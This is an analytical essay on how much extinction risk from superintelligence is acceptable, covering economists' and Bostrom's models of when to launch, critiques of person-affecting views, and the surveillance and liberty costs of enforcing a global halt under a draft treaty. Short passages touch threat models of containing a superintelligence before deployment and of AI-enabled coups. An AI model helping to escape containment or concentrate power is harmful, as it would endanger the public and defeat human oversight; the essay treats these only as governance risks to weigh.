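Most AI companies avoid stating an acceptable level of risk as a probability. Instead, they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for example at hacking, that require stronger safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that companies should also say how much risk is too much and use that limit to help choose their capability thresholds. Companies would still base day-to-day decisions mainly on capabilities, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.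 The three researchers think regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

So far, experts have done most of the work of deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on a roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop, with participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% for how it decided how much risk to tolerate. The reviewers found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable, or justified departing from the norms of other industries. It scored higher, at 34%, for turning its tolerance into working rules.

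*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society must settle what balance of risk and benefit it will accept before regulators can say whether a system is safe enough. Without such a standard, the paper warns, developers can use the language of safety engineering to describe thresholds that nobody can verify.

### Everyone at 10%, or 10% of everyone

Jones's planner considers a 10% chance that everyone dies no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people disagree. If 10% of people died, the survivors could raise the orphans, finish what the dead had begun and have children of their own, none of which would be possible after extinction.

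If 10% of people were certain to die, 800 million would be killed, whereas the gamble would most likely kill nobody. Someone who cared only about people alive today might reasonably prefer the gamble. HSE's inspectors faced a smaller version of the question. One of their measures gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once, but after researchers questioned this weighting, the guidance was to rely on the expected number of deaths. By that measure, Jones's two cases are equally bad.

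In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain mathematically why people might disagree with Jones. They ask how much less a future benefit is worth because somebody may not live to enjoy it. If m is a person's yearly chance of dying from causes other than human extinction and M is the yearly chance of extinction, a purely selfish person discounts the future at about m + M a year, treating both risks alike. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants discounts it at about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. In a stable population, births offset individual deaths and only M remains, because a family line can continue through children after individual deaths but not after extinction.

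Growiec and Prettner cite a similar evolutionary argument from the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson. If one in ten members of a population dies childless in every generation, the survivors can make up for this by having about 11% more children. If instead the whole population has a one in ten chance of dying out in each generation, extra children don't help, and the chance of extinction within ten generations is 65%. Natural selection should therefore favor creatures that fear shared risks more than risks each individual faces separately.

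This may explain the instinct without justifying it, since people try to overcome many of their evolved fears. A better justification would be that humanity's survival matters in itself, or that future people count, and a person could believe either without caring about their genes.

Growiec and Prettner also conclude that when people learn extinction is more likely, they discount the future more heavily, so they have less reason to spend money now to prevent a later disaster. People could dread extinction more than individual death and still spend too little on avoiding it.

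### Leaders' tolerance and the public's

In practice, a few political leaders and chief executives will probably decide whether to accept the risk, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that these people are unusually tolerant of existential risk. If so, humanity as a whole would act as though it were far less cautious than the average person, or even risk-seeking. Whose preferences count could matter enormously, because the highest acceptable chance of extinction depends heavily on how risk-averse the decision-maker is.

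Leaders' decisions to keep building are only indirect evidence of how much risk they want to take. Several have put the chance of disaster at 10–25% and continued, which may reflect a high tolerance for risk, or a belief that rivals will build superintelligence anyway and that dropping out would make everyone less safe. Growiec and Prettner accept that competition could force leaders to take gambles they would rather avoid.

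Few people have said outright what chance of catastrophe they would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson discusses his "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He had previously said it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this as a forecast that AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Mowshowitz asked him why he thought the chance was so low.

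Aaronson pointed out that he had never said that. He then gave a forecast, which happened also to be about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and favored going ahead with extreme caution. If his forecast had been 20% and his tolerance the same, he would have had a strong reason to stop. His tolerance depends on how much he values knowledge, and a person less interested in the great questions might accept no risk at all for the answers.

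Public opinion in the United States has become less favorable to AI. Since April 2024, the sociologist Jason Jones (not the Jones whose model is described above) has asked 11 American adults every day how far they support further development of AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. Average support rose until about April 2025 and then fell. It was 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey and 0.46 in the 30 days to May 2026 (Jones 2026, *Support for AI Development*).

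The 8,551 respondents also rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each step up this scale was associated with about 0.2 points more support for AI, or about two points between the least and most willing. People who were not at all willing to take risks were roughly neutral on average. This is consistent with the idea that attitudes to risk affect which plans people prefer, but does not prove it. Men, for instance, supported AI more than women did, and the sample came from an online panel that was not fully representative. We also cannot tell from people's general willingness to take risks what they would accept on behalf of everyone else.

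No published survey seems to have asked people directly what risk of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Some surveys have asked people how likely they think a disaster is. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the typical member of a self-selected Harvard audience put the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40–60%, while the median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll on superintelligence came closer to measuring risk tolerance but did not give people a probability to accept or refuse.

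The evidence is better on whom people would trust with the decision. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered US voters and about 120 AI experts. More than half of each group wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and NGOs to manage the risks of advanced AI. About 26% of the voters and 15% of the experts chose technology companies.

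## People alive now and future generations

Future generations cannot vote on superintelligence, so people alive now have to decide how much weight to give future people's welfare. Nick Bostrom has worked out what follows from two different answers. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who might ever live and concludes that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction slightly less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people alive now and usually favors a delay of a few years at most.

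### Ten million years for one percentage point

In his 2003 argument, Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10 trillion stars, and supposes that 10 billion people could live around each. On these figures, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster.

This is a stronger reason to avoid extinction than to hurry, because extinction would waste everything that is available and a delay would waste only a tiny share. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically delay technology by only years or decades. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

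The argument assumes that a good life counts equally no matter how many others there are or how far in the future it is lived, though Bostrom thinks a weaker version of these assumptions would be enough. He also noticed that the conclusion is different for someone who cares only about existing people. Those people benefit only if they live long enough, so someone who cares only about them must weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk of extinction, and should put more emphasis on speed.

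### The 97% result

In the simplest model of the 2026 paper, the only choice is whether to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

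(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on what medicine could achieve. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

Bostrom has told a critic that this model shows only that launching at any risk below 97% would raise life expectancy under these assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out much else that matters, including the possibility of waiting for the risk to fall.

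### When each planner would launch

Suppose two planners agree on all the facts, including that launching superintelligence today would carry a 50% risk of extinction and that safety research is lowering that risk by 10% a year. One planner cares only about how many years of life people alive now have left, and the other cares only about whether humanity survives.

Let p be the risk at any given time and λ = 0.1 the rate at which it falls. A living person's yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, so a launch gives them an expected (1 − p)/m₁ years. Waiting one more year adds a year of ordinary life and lowers the risk by λp, which is worth λp/m₁ years. But the person has a chance m₀ of dying during that year and missing the launch. The first planner should therefore wait as long as

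1 + λp/m₁ > m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

The two sides are equal when p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ), or about 19.4%. The risk takes ln(0.50/0.194)/0.1 ≈ 9.5 years to fall from 50% to that level.

Bostrom derives the same rule in Appendix A of his paper by maximizing life expectancy. His formula for the best delay is (1/λ) × ln[p₀(m₀ + λ)/(m₀ − m₁)], where p₀ is the starting risk. He converts a fall of 10% a year into a λ of 0.105, which brings the launch about a month earlier.

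The second planner needs to know what else might end humanity. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers create a background extinction risk of r = 0.1% a year, and that a successful launch would remove it. Waiting another year raises the chance of a safe launch by λp, but carries a chance r of losing a future that had a probability 1 − p of going well. The planner should wait until λp = r(1 − p), which gives p = r/(r + λ), or about 1%. Reaching that level takes about 39 years, from ln(0.50/0.0099)/0.1.

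| | Launch now | After 9.5 years | After 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk at launch | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| People alive now who live to see the launch | 100% | 79% | 38% |
| Average years left to people alive now | 700 | 899 | 545 |
| Chance that humanity survives | 50% | 80% | 95% |

Launching superintelligence today at a 50% risk would give people alive now a longer life expectancy than waiting 39 years for a 1% risk. If a planner who prioritizes future generations launched on the date preferred by one who prioritizes people alive now, humanity's chance of survival would be 15 percentage points lower.

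How far apart the two planners are depends on the speed of safety research:

| How fast the risk falls | Only people alive now count | Only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Launch at once | Wait 170 years |
| 10% a year | Wait 9.5 years | Wait 39 years |
| By half every year | Wait 4 years | Wait 8 years |

If research is quick, both planners want a delay of several years, and their values hardly affect which plan they support today. If it is slow, one wants to launch immediately and the other wants a halt that would outlast everyone now alive. If the background risk were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the second planner would wait only 17 years, because a long delay would itself be dangerous.

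### Discounting and better lives

The first planner treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to one next year. Many people care less about distant years, and economists represent this with a discount rate. Bostrom uses 3% a year as a medium value. He also considers the possibility that success would make life better as well as longer. His formulas give these delays for the same example:

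| Life after success | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.5 years | 11.6 years |
| Twice as good | 9.3 years | 6.7 years |
| Infinitely better | 9.2 years | 3.4 years |

If success only makes life longer, most of the benefit comes in later centuries, so discounting the future shrinks that benefit and makes waiting more attractive. If success also makes life much better, the improvement starts at launch, and an impatient person doesn't want to delay it.

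Even if the future were infinitely good, people alive now would, in this example, still wait more than three years to launch, until the risk was about 35%. Dying in a failed launch would deprive them of that future too.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this with a utility curvature of 0.26, a modest value taken from studies of how people value length of life. With 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch, this lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to about 8.5 years. So a person-affecting planner can be averse to risk and still want to launch within a decade.

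### Moving fast, then pausing

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall fastest just after developers had built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deployed it widely. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how their methods will carry over. Once they have the system, they can test it directly and use it in safety research. He supposes that safety work would advance very rapidly for a few weeks or months, then quickly for perhaps a year, and then slow down for a long time as researchers ran out of easier problems.

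A short pause at that point would therefore improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier or later. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If planners can also control how quickly the system arrives, their best choice in the model is often to speed up development so that they reach the productive stage sooner.

Safety tests could help decide when the pause should end. Bostrom imagines tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. They would seldom distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but a very dangerous system would fail repeatedly. Developers should then commit to a rule for acting on the results rather than to an end date.

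Bostrom and Amodei both want a pause near the end, but Amodei also wants to slow down now because he believes researchers can already learn a lot from current models. Bostrom's plan depends on developers being able to contain a finished superintelligence while they study it. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the period before deployment could be among the most dangerous.

### The old, the sick and the poor

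People who expect to die soon have the most to lose from a delay. In the example without discounting, someone with 10 years left should want to launch almost immediately, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait 13 years. People whose lives are hard also have reason to launch sooner, because they have less to lose and more to gain. With 3% discounting, a person whose life would become ten times as good should wait 4 years, compared with 6.7 years for a person whose life would become twice as good.

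Many people think governments should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom points out that doing so would move the best launch date earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor all have reason to hurry. People who are healthy and comfortable may be better able to wait.

One reply is that people who reach about 70 have had a full life, so the young have the stronger claim. Bostrom objects that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He adds that old people often value their remaining time highly even now. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would trade at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

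A more serious difficulty is that the poor might not receive the benefits. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves this out of his models. A poor person who expected to face the same risk as everyone else but receive hardly any of the cures would have little reason to want an early launch.

### How a pause can misfire

Even when a delay is best according to a model, trying to bring one about could do harm. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, several of which concern timing. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. If campaigners failed to win a pause and no disaster followed, people might ignore their next warning. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended, leaving society no time to adapt to weaker systems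 first.

A pause could also push research underground or to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift research into the military, making it less open and increasing the risk of a coup. An international agreement could tempt some countries to cheat and lead others to accuse them of cheating, perhaps starting a conflict. Even campaigning for a pause could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value and intensify the race.

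A pause could also damage politics and the economy. Badly written rules might produce paperwork without reducing the danger. A recession could leave people fighting over limited resources, and campaigners could become violent or provoke AI companies into playing down the risks and sidelining safety researchers. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to dangers that more advanced AI might have removed. Enforcing a pause could push society toward totalitarianism. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and Bostrom suggests that nobody would have to intend this if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

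He worries least about a leading developer pausing until its lead runs out, because such a pause needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimated the current lead at only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses his model recommends.

These dangers should worry an impersonal planner at least as much as a person-affecting one. By the arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste*, a pause that raised existential risk by one percentage point, for example by handing the lead to a reckless developer, would do more harm than a 10-million-year delay. Someone who cares mostly about future generations therefore has a strong reason to want safety, but still needs evidence that a particular pause would provide it.

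### When concern for the future favors a gamble

In economists' models, a planner with a low discount rate gives more weight to distant years, including those lived by people not yet born. Whether this makes the planner take fewer risks with the future, as one might expect, depends on what superintelligence is assumed to bring.

| Model and assumed benefit | Cutoff with more discounting | Cutoff with less discounting |
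|---|---|---|
| Jones, curvature 2: infinite consumption | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Jones, curvature 2: infinite consumption and half the mortality | 30% | 91% |
| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 1: 30% growth | 34% | 88% |
| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 2: 30% growth | 0.0013% | 0.0002% |

In the first two rows, Jones lowers the discount rate, after allowing for births and deaths, from 2% to 0.55% a year. If AI brings only wealth, this makes the planner more cautious. When curvature is above 1, the cutoff falls toward zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would destroy an almost endless future that more wealth could improve only slightly.

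Longer lives reverse the result because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so halving mortality makes the population grow faster forever. The planner's discount rate falls from 0.55% without AI to 0.05% with it, which makes the future about 11 times as valuable. The gamble is then worth taking at any risk below 1 − 1/11, or about 91%.

This figure is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the number of births each year is fixed, it drops to 50%, the same risk that a doubled lifespan alone would justify. The model also leaves out the option of waiting, and concern for the future supports such an enormous gamble here only because the model includes no safer way to get the longer lives. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the best policy would be to launch at a risk of about 5%, even with the faster population growth (ignoring the small gain from extra wealth).

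Growiec and Prettner leave mortality out of their model, in which the effect of patience depends on curvature. They write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their results support this at a curvature of 1, where cutting the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the tolerable risk from 34% to 88%. But at 1.5, the value they consider realistic, the same cut lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, and at 2 it lowers the risk to about a sixth of its original level.

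If the utility function has a curvature of 1, a patient planner sees ever larger gains from faster growth. With a curvature of 2, AI would only help humanity approach the ceiling on well-being sooner, while extinction would be a permanent loss. Two planners who care equally about the distant future can therefore disagree about whether faster growth is worth the risk of extinction, because they assume different curvatures.

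### Do living people care only about themselves?

Bostrom's 2026 paper angered some people who had learned from him to worry about extinction. Häggström accepts that aligned superintelligence could greatly extend life, but objects that Bostrom counts only existing people. Bostrom says he is leaving the impersonal analysis for later work. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when a disaster might come before the rest is written.

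He also thinks the paper misrepresents what living people want. He expects that most would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, let alone 20% or 95%. This is only a guess, though a plausible one. He adds that the paper does not mention consent, an omission he regards as shockingly elitist.

Readers who discussed the paper online objected that many living people want their children to be happy and the world to continue after them. A planner who served living people would count these wishes. Bostrom thinks love within families roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. This answer works only for relatives who are already alive. People not yet born can't want an earlier launch for their grandmother's sake, so they have no wish that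 would offset a living person's wish for humanity to continue, which favors a later launch.

Even a modest sacrifice for later generations would make a large difference. If people in the worked example gave up 10% of their own expected years, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine and a half. The extinction risk at launch would fall from 19% to 7%, and humanity's chance of survival would rise from 80% to 91%.

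Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view only part of a more plausible view, but worth studying separately. He also argued that it is closer to how governments behave than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Critics pointed to policies on climate change and nuclear waste, which look many decades or even centuries ahead. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on these than on their present citizens, and often leave large debts to later ones. He is probably right that few people care equally about all generations, but his critics need only the much weaker claim that most people would mind if humanity ended.

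Another reader asked whether it would be right to kill 97% of people to give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The simplest model treats this as equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. If future generations count at all, the killing is better, since the survivors could have children. Bostrom responded that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers match. He added that the killing would leave some people with vastly more life than others, which matters to anyone who cares about equality. His first reply is good, but it implies that we cannot determine what is permissible from expected years of life alone.

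Some readers took his side. One argued that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including the critics' own parents, by delaying medical progress. He also rejected the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, because giving significant moral weight to each of 10²³ potential people would make the billions now alive count for almost nothing by comparison, and he would not take seriously any morality with that result. Others answered that failing to provide a cure is different from causing a disease. He replied that a government that forcibly stopped a surgeon from operating would surely harm the patient. But he admitted that his case for speed depends largely on the risk of extinction being low, so his dispute with supporters of a pause is partly factual.

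### Preventing catastrophes without counting future people

Someone who gives no weight to future generations still has strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe, because it would kill people alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future people do not matter.

They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since 5 billion is about five-ninths of the world's population, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about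 ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

Governments already value small reductions in the risk of death when they decide how much to spend on safety. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, lowering each American's risk from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $10,000 per person, or more than $3 trillion for the whole country. Risk estimates are speculative, especially for AI, but many precautions would be worth their cost even if the true risk were much lower.

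Shulman and Thornley think this argument is better suited to a democracy than longtermism, the view that people should give special priority to the long-term future. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. They estimate that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would still let governments pay for projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which civilization could recover, as far as people today are willing to fund them.

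Cost-benefit analysis does not support delaying superintelligence for decades, because it counts the cures that people alive now would miss as a loss. It supports safety research much more clearly, and this research would help both planners in the worked example. If more research made the risk halve every year instead of falling by 10%, people alive now could expect about 1,230 more years of life instead of 899, and humanity's chance of survival under the second planner would rise from 95% to 99%.

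## The liberty cost of enforcing a global halt

A halt lasting decades might protect future generations, but governments would have to enforce it on people alive now. How much liberty those people would lose depends largely on what inspectors need to see and whom they need to watch. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough for a rough estimate.

### What enforcement would require

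The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Anyone planning a smaller run that still exceeds 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would have to show officials all the code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written permission. Runs below 10²² operations would need no approval.

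Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would need permission to move or destroy them. Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously, for example with cameras and power measurements. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

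Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Each country would set its own penalties. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers prison sentences plausible and lists 28 measures that could help check compliance, including search warrants, employee-monitoring software, polygraphs and sting operations. He warns that some of the 28 may prove undesirable.

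If officials suspected a secret project, they could demand access to the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions, then sabotage or seizure of their chips, and military strikes as a last resort. The same would apply to countries that never joined. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

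| Measure | Whose liberty it limits | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | AI developers | A ban on the largest runs and prior approval for medium ones |
| Chip tracking | Chip makers and owners of large clusters | Owners keep their chips but lose privacy and some control |
| Research limits | Thousands to tens of thousands of specialists | They may not study, teach or publish some ideas, and officials may question them |
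| Inspections of suspected sites | People who own or work at the sites | Searches at a day's notice |
| Sanctions and force | Everyone in a targeted country | Anything from lost trade to death |

The number of researchers affected depends on how broadly officials apply the restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The most relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Most other people could keep using existing AI without ever meeting an inspector.

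### How the burden grows

As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to train an equally capable model, so inspectors have to watch smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten this to about eight months. Eventually, people could train dangerous models on ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all of these computers and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

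The research ban would severely restrict a small number of specialists so that governments would not have to monitor everyone's computers. But it would be hard to enforce. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models were developed on fewer than eight H100 chips, which is below the treaty's limit and practically undetectable. He guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level.

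If progress slowed in proportion to research, the two and a half years would become about 25 if 10% of the research continued, and about 250 if 1% did. At the faster rate of progress, those figures would be about 7 and 70 years. A halt meant to last for decades could therefore start with modest inspections and end with very intrusive ones, even if most researchers obeyed the ban.

Better hardware has a similar effect. If the price of computing fell by three-quarters, a cluster at the treaty's limit would cost $125,000 instead of $500,000, so many more people could afford one. More efficient chips also use less electricity, which makes a data center easier to hide. The ban on chip research would slow these changes but could not undo the progress made before the treaty.

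The burden would grow suddenly if someone had already trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a few are enough to run it. Inspectors would then have to monitor small clusters and check what people used AI for. Since countries could not prove to one another that they had deleted every copy of the model, they might eventually have to switch off their AI chips altogether.

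For the purpose of enforcing a halt, a model is dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a catastrophically harmful one. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of this. But AI now does much of the work of building its successors, so that judgment may be out of date. Enforcing a halt today could require much more monitoring of ordinary AI use than the treaty's main provisions suggest.

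One reason for hope, according to Scher, is that people object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. If AI did most of the research, inspectors could concentrate on those systems. But AI systems are also easier to copy and hide than people.

### The case for accepting surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known philosophical argument for accepting such controls. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

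As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of them. Governments could not rely on punishment to deter people willing to die, so they would have to catch them before they attacked.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. These changes might include policing that can stop almost anyone from carrying out a forbidden act, and global institutions that can make states cooperate. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

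The most extreme policing he describes is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck and AI looks for suspicious behavior. If this cost about $140 per person each year, governments could watch everyone for less than 1% of global income.

Developing superintelligence still takes scarce chips from a few factories, so it isn't yet like a bomb made from household materials. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to act early. Governments could watch data centers now, but later they might have to choose between watching everyone and accepting the danger. Bostrom adds that international agreements and surveillance systems take years to build, while a new danger might appear with only days of warning.

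But the hypothesis does not favor a halt over every other plan. Bostrom acknowledges that one dominant superpower could, in theory, protect the world by imposing controls on everyone else. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) also suggests that the danger of failed cooperation might be a reason to prefer a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, an argument that a supporter of racing could use too.

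The economist Robin Hanson is skeptical of the hypothesis that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and he warns against relying too much on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of a halt often point out that the world already controls nuclear technology without watching everyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, but few people have met one of its inspectors. Countries that accept inspections can still have nuclear power. Scher and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI chips, in which countries that accept monitoring could keep using them.

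The comparison with nuclear weapons works well for large data centers, which are easy to find and use a great deal of electricity, but less well for research. A nuclear bomb requires material that is difficult to produce, while a better algorithm is an idea that people can develop on a small computer and send anywhere.

Humanity has also survived failures of nuclear controls. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so their inspectors would need a better record than nuclear inspectors, which would probably require more intrusive methods.

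Nuclear controls have also limited speech. A US law of 1946 made information about building atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. In 1979 the government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. The ban on AI research would raise the same question for a field with many more peaceful uses.

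### Powers that spread

Critics of strong enforcement worry that governments will use their new powers for other purposes. One example is the US rules on exporting weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for controlling research. The government classified encryption, which protects ordinary people's privacy, as a weapon and used the rules until 1996 to hold back its development and use by private companies.

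The treaty would make such growth easy. Its technical body could lower the limits on chips and training and extend the research ban to new kinds of AI. In an emergency, its director could make some of these changes immediately, for up to 30 days. Officials need this flexibility because technology changes quickly, but it would make it hard for the public to tell a necessary update from an abuse of power.

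The proposed authority would have little outside supervision. At first, only the United States and China would sit on its governing council. They could amend the treaty whenever they agreed, while other countries could only make recommendations. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, which would make it hard for either to use the authority against the other, but nobody could overrule the two of them together.

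The veto also lets the United States or China block a search of its own territory, because the council must agree unanimously before inspectors can search a suspected site. Each could still use its own spies, but the treaty's strongest inspection power would be least reliable in the countries most capable of building superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and conduct extensive surveillance, and that narrow powers, transparency and international oversight could reduce abuse. Their treaty would also forbid countries from using enforcement as an excuse to seize territory or change another country's government. They are right that this is far from a world government, because the authority would mostly inspect data centers and would depend on two rivals with little reason to trust each other.

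Bostrom suggests a technical safeguard he calls structured transparency. A surveillance system could require permission from several independent groups before it operated, and show officials only the information they needed. He also argues that building a system carefully in calm times might keep governments from rushing to build a worse one in a crisis. But he accepts that a system kept in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that it is uncertain how well the safeguards would work.

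The same tension affects plans that stop short of a halt. Barnett wants governments to preserve the option of restraining AI, and thinks they could do so now with relatively few downsides. He also expects that slowing or steering AI would require largely the same monitoring as stopping it, at least if governments want to be confident that others are complying. Someone who fears what officials would do with that monitoring therefore has a reason to oppose strict pacing too.

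### Could tyranny be as final as extinction?

A bad government normally faces competition from better ones and may lose citizens who leave. A world government would face neither pressure. If an extreme ideology or a narrow interest group captured it, Bostrom writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never let anyone try an alternative. On an impersonal view, a regime that lasted for millions of years could waste nearly as much of the future as extinction would.

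Supporters of a halt can answer that people living under a tyranny, or their grandchildren, may still overthrow it, while extinction is irreversible. They can add that superintelligence is the technology most likely to make a tyranny permanent, for the reason Aschenbrenner gave in arguing for a race, and that a halt would prevent a dictator from getting it.

This is a strong reply, but it has two limits. Existing AI may be good enough for much of the surveillance a dictator would want. And if the officials enforcing the halt became tyrants, they could build superintelligence and would be in the best position to hide it.

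### Power under the other plans

The alternatives to a halt also threaten liberty. Scher and colleagues argue that on the present course, a private company, perhaps in partnership with a government, will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its makers could control it, one to ten people might hold unrivaled economic and military power. Someone who controlled enough AI systems could stage a coup without persuading an army to take part.

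A national race could concentrate power even if a democracy won. To keep its lead, a government might move development into a secret state project that most legislators and judges could not oversee. A president who controlled the project could then use it against political opponents. Supporters of racing usually compare an American victory with a Chinese one, but it also matters who in America would control the result.

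Diffusion spreads power more widely at first. But if widely available AI helped individuals kill millions of people, frightened citizens might demand the kind of surveillance that supporters of diffusion most want to avoid. Bostrom imagines that after a few cities were destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

| Plan | Who could gain too much power | What might restrain them |
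|---|---|---|
| Halt | The states that control inspections | Rivalry between them, and narrow legal powers |
| Race | The leaders of the winning project | Their country's courts, legislature and voters |
| Pacing | Regulators and the few companies they allow at the frontier | National law, public scrutiny and competition |
| Diffusion | People who misuse AI, or governments that respond with mass surveillance | Many independent users and strong defenses |

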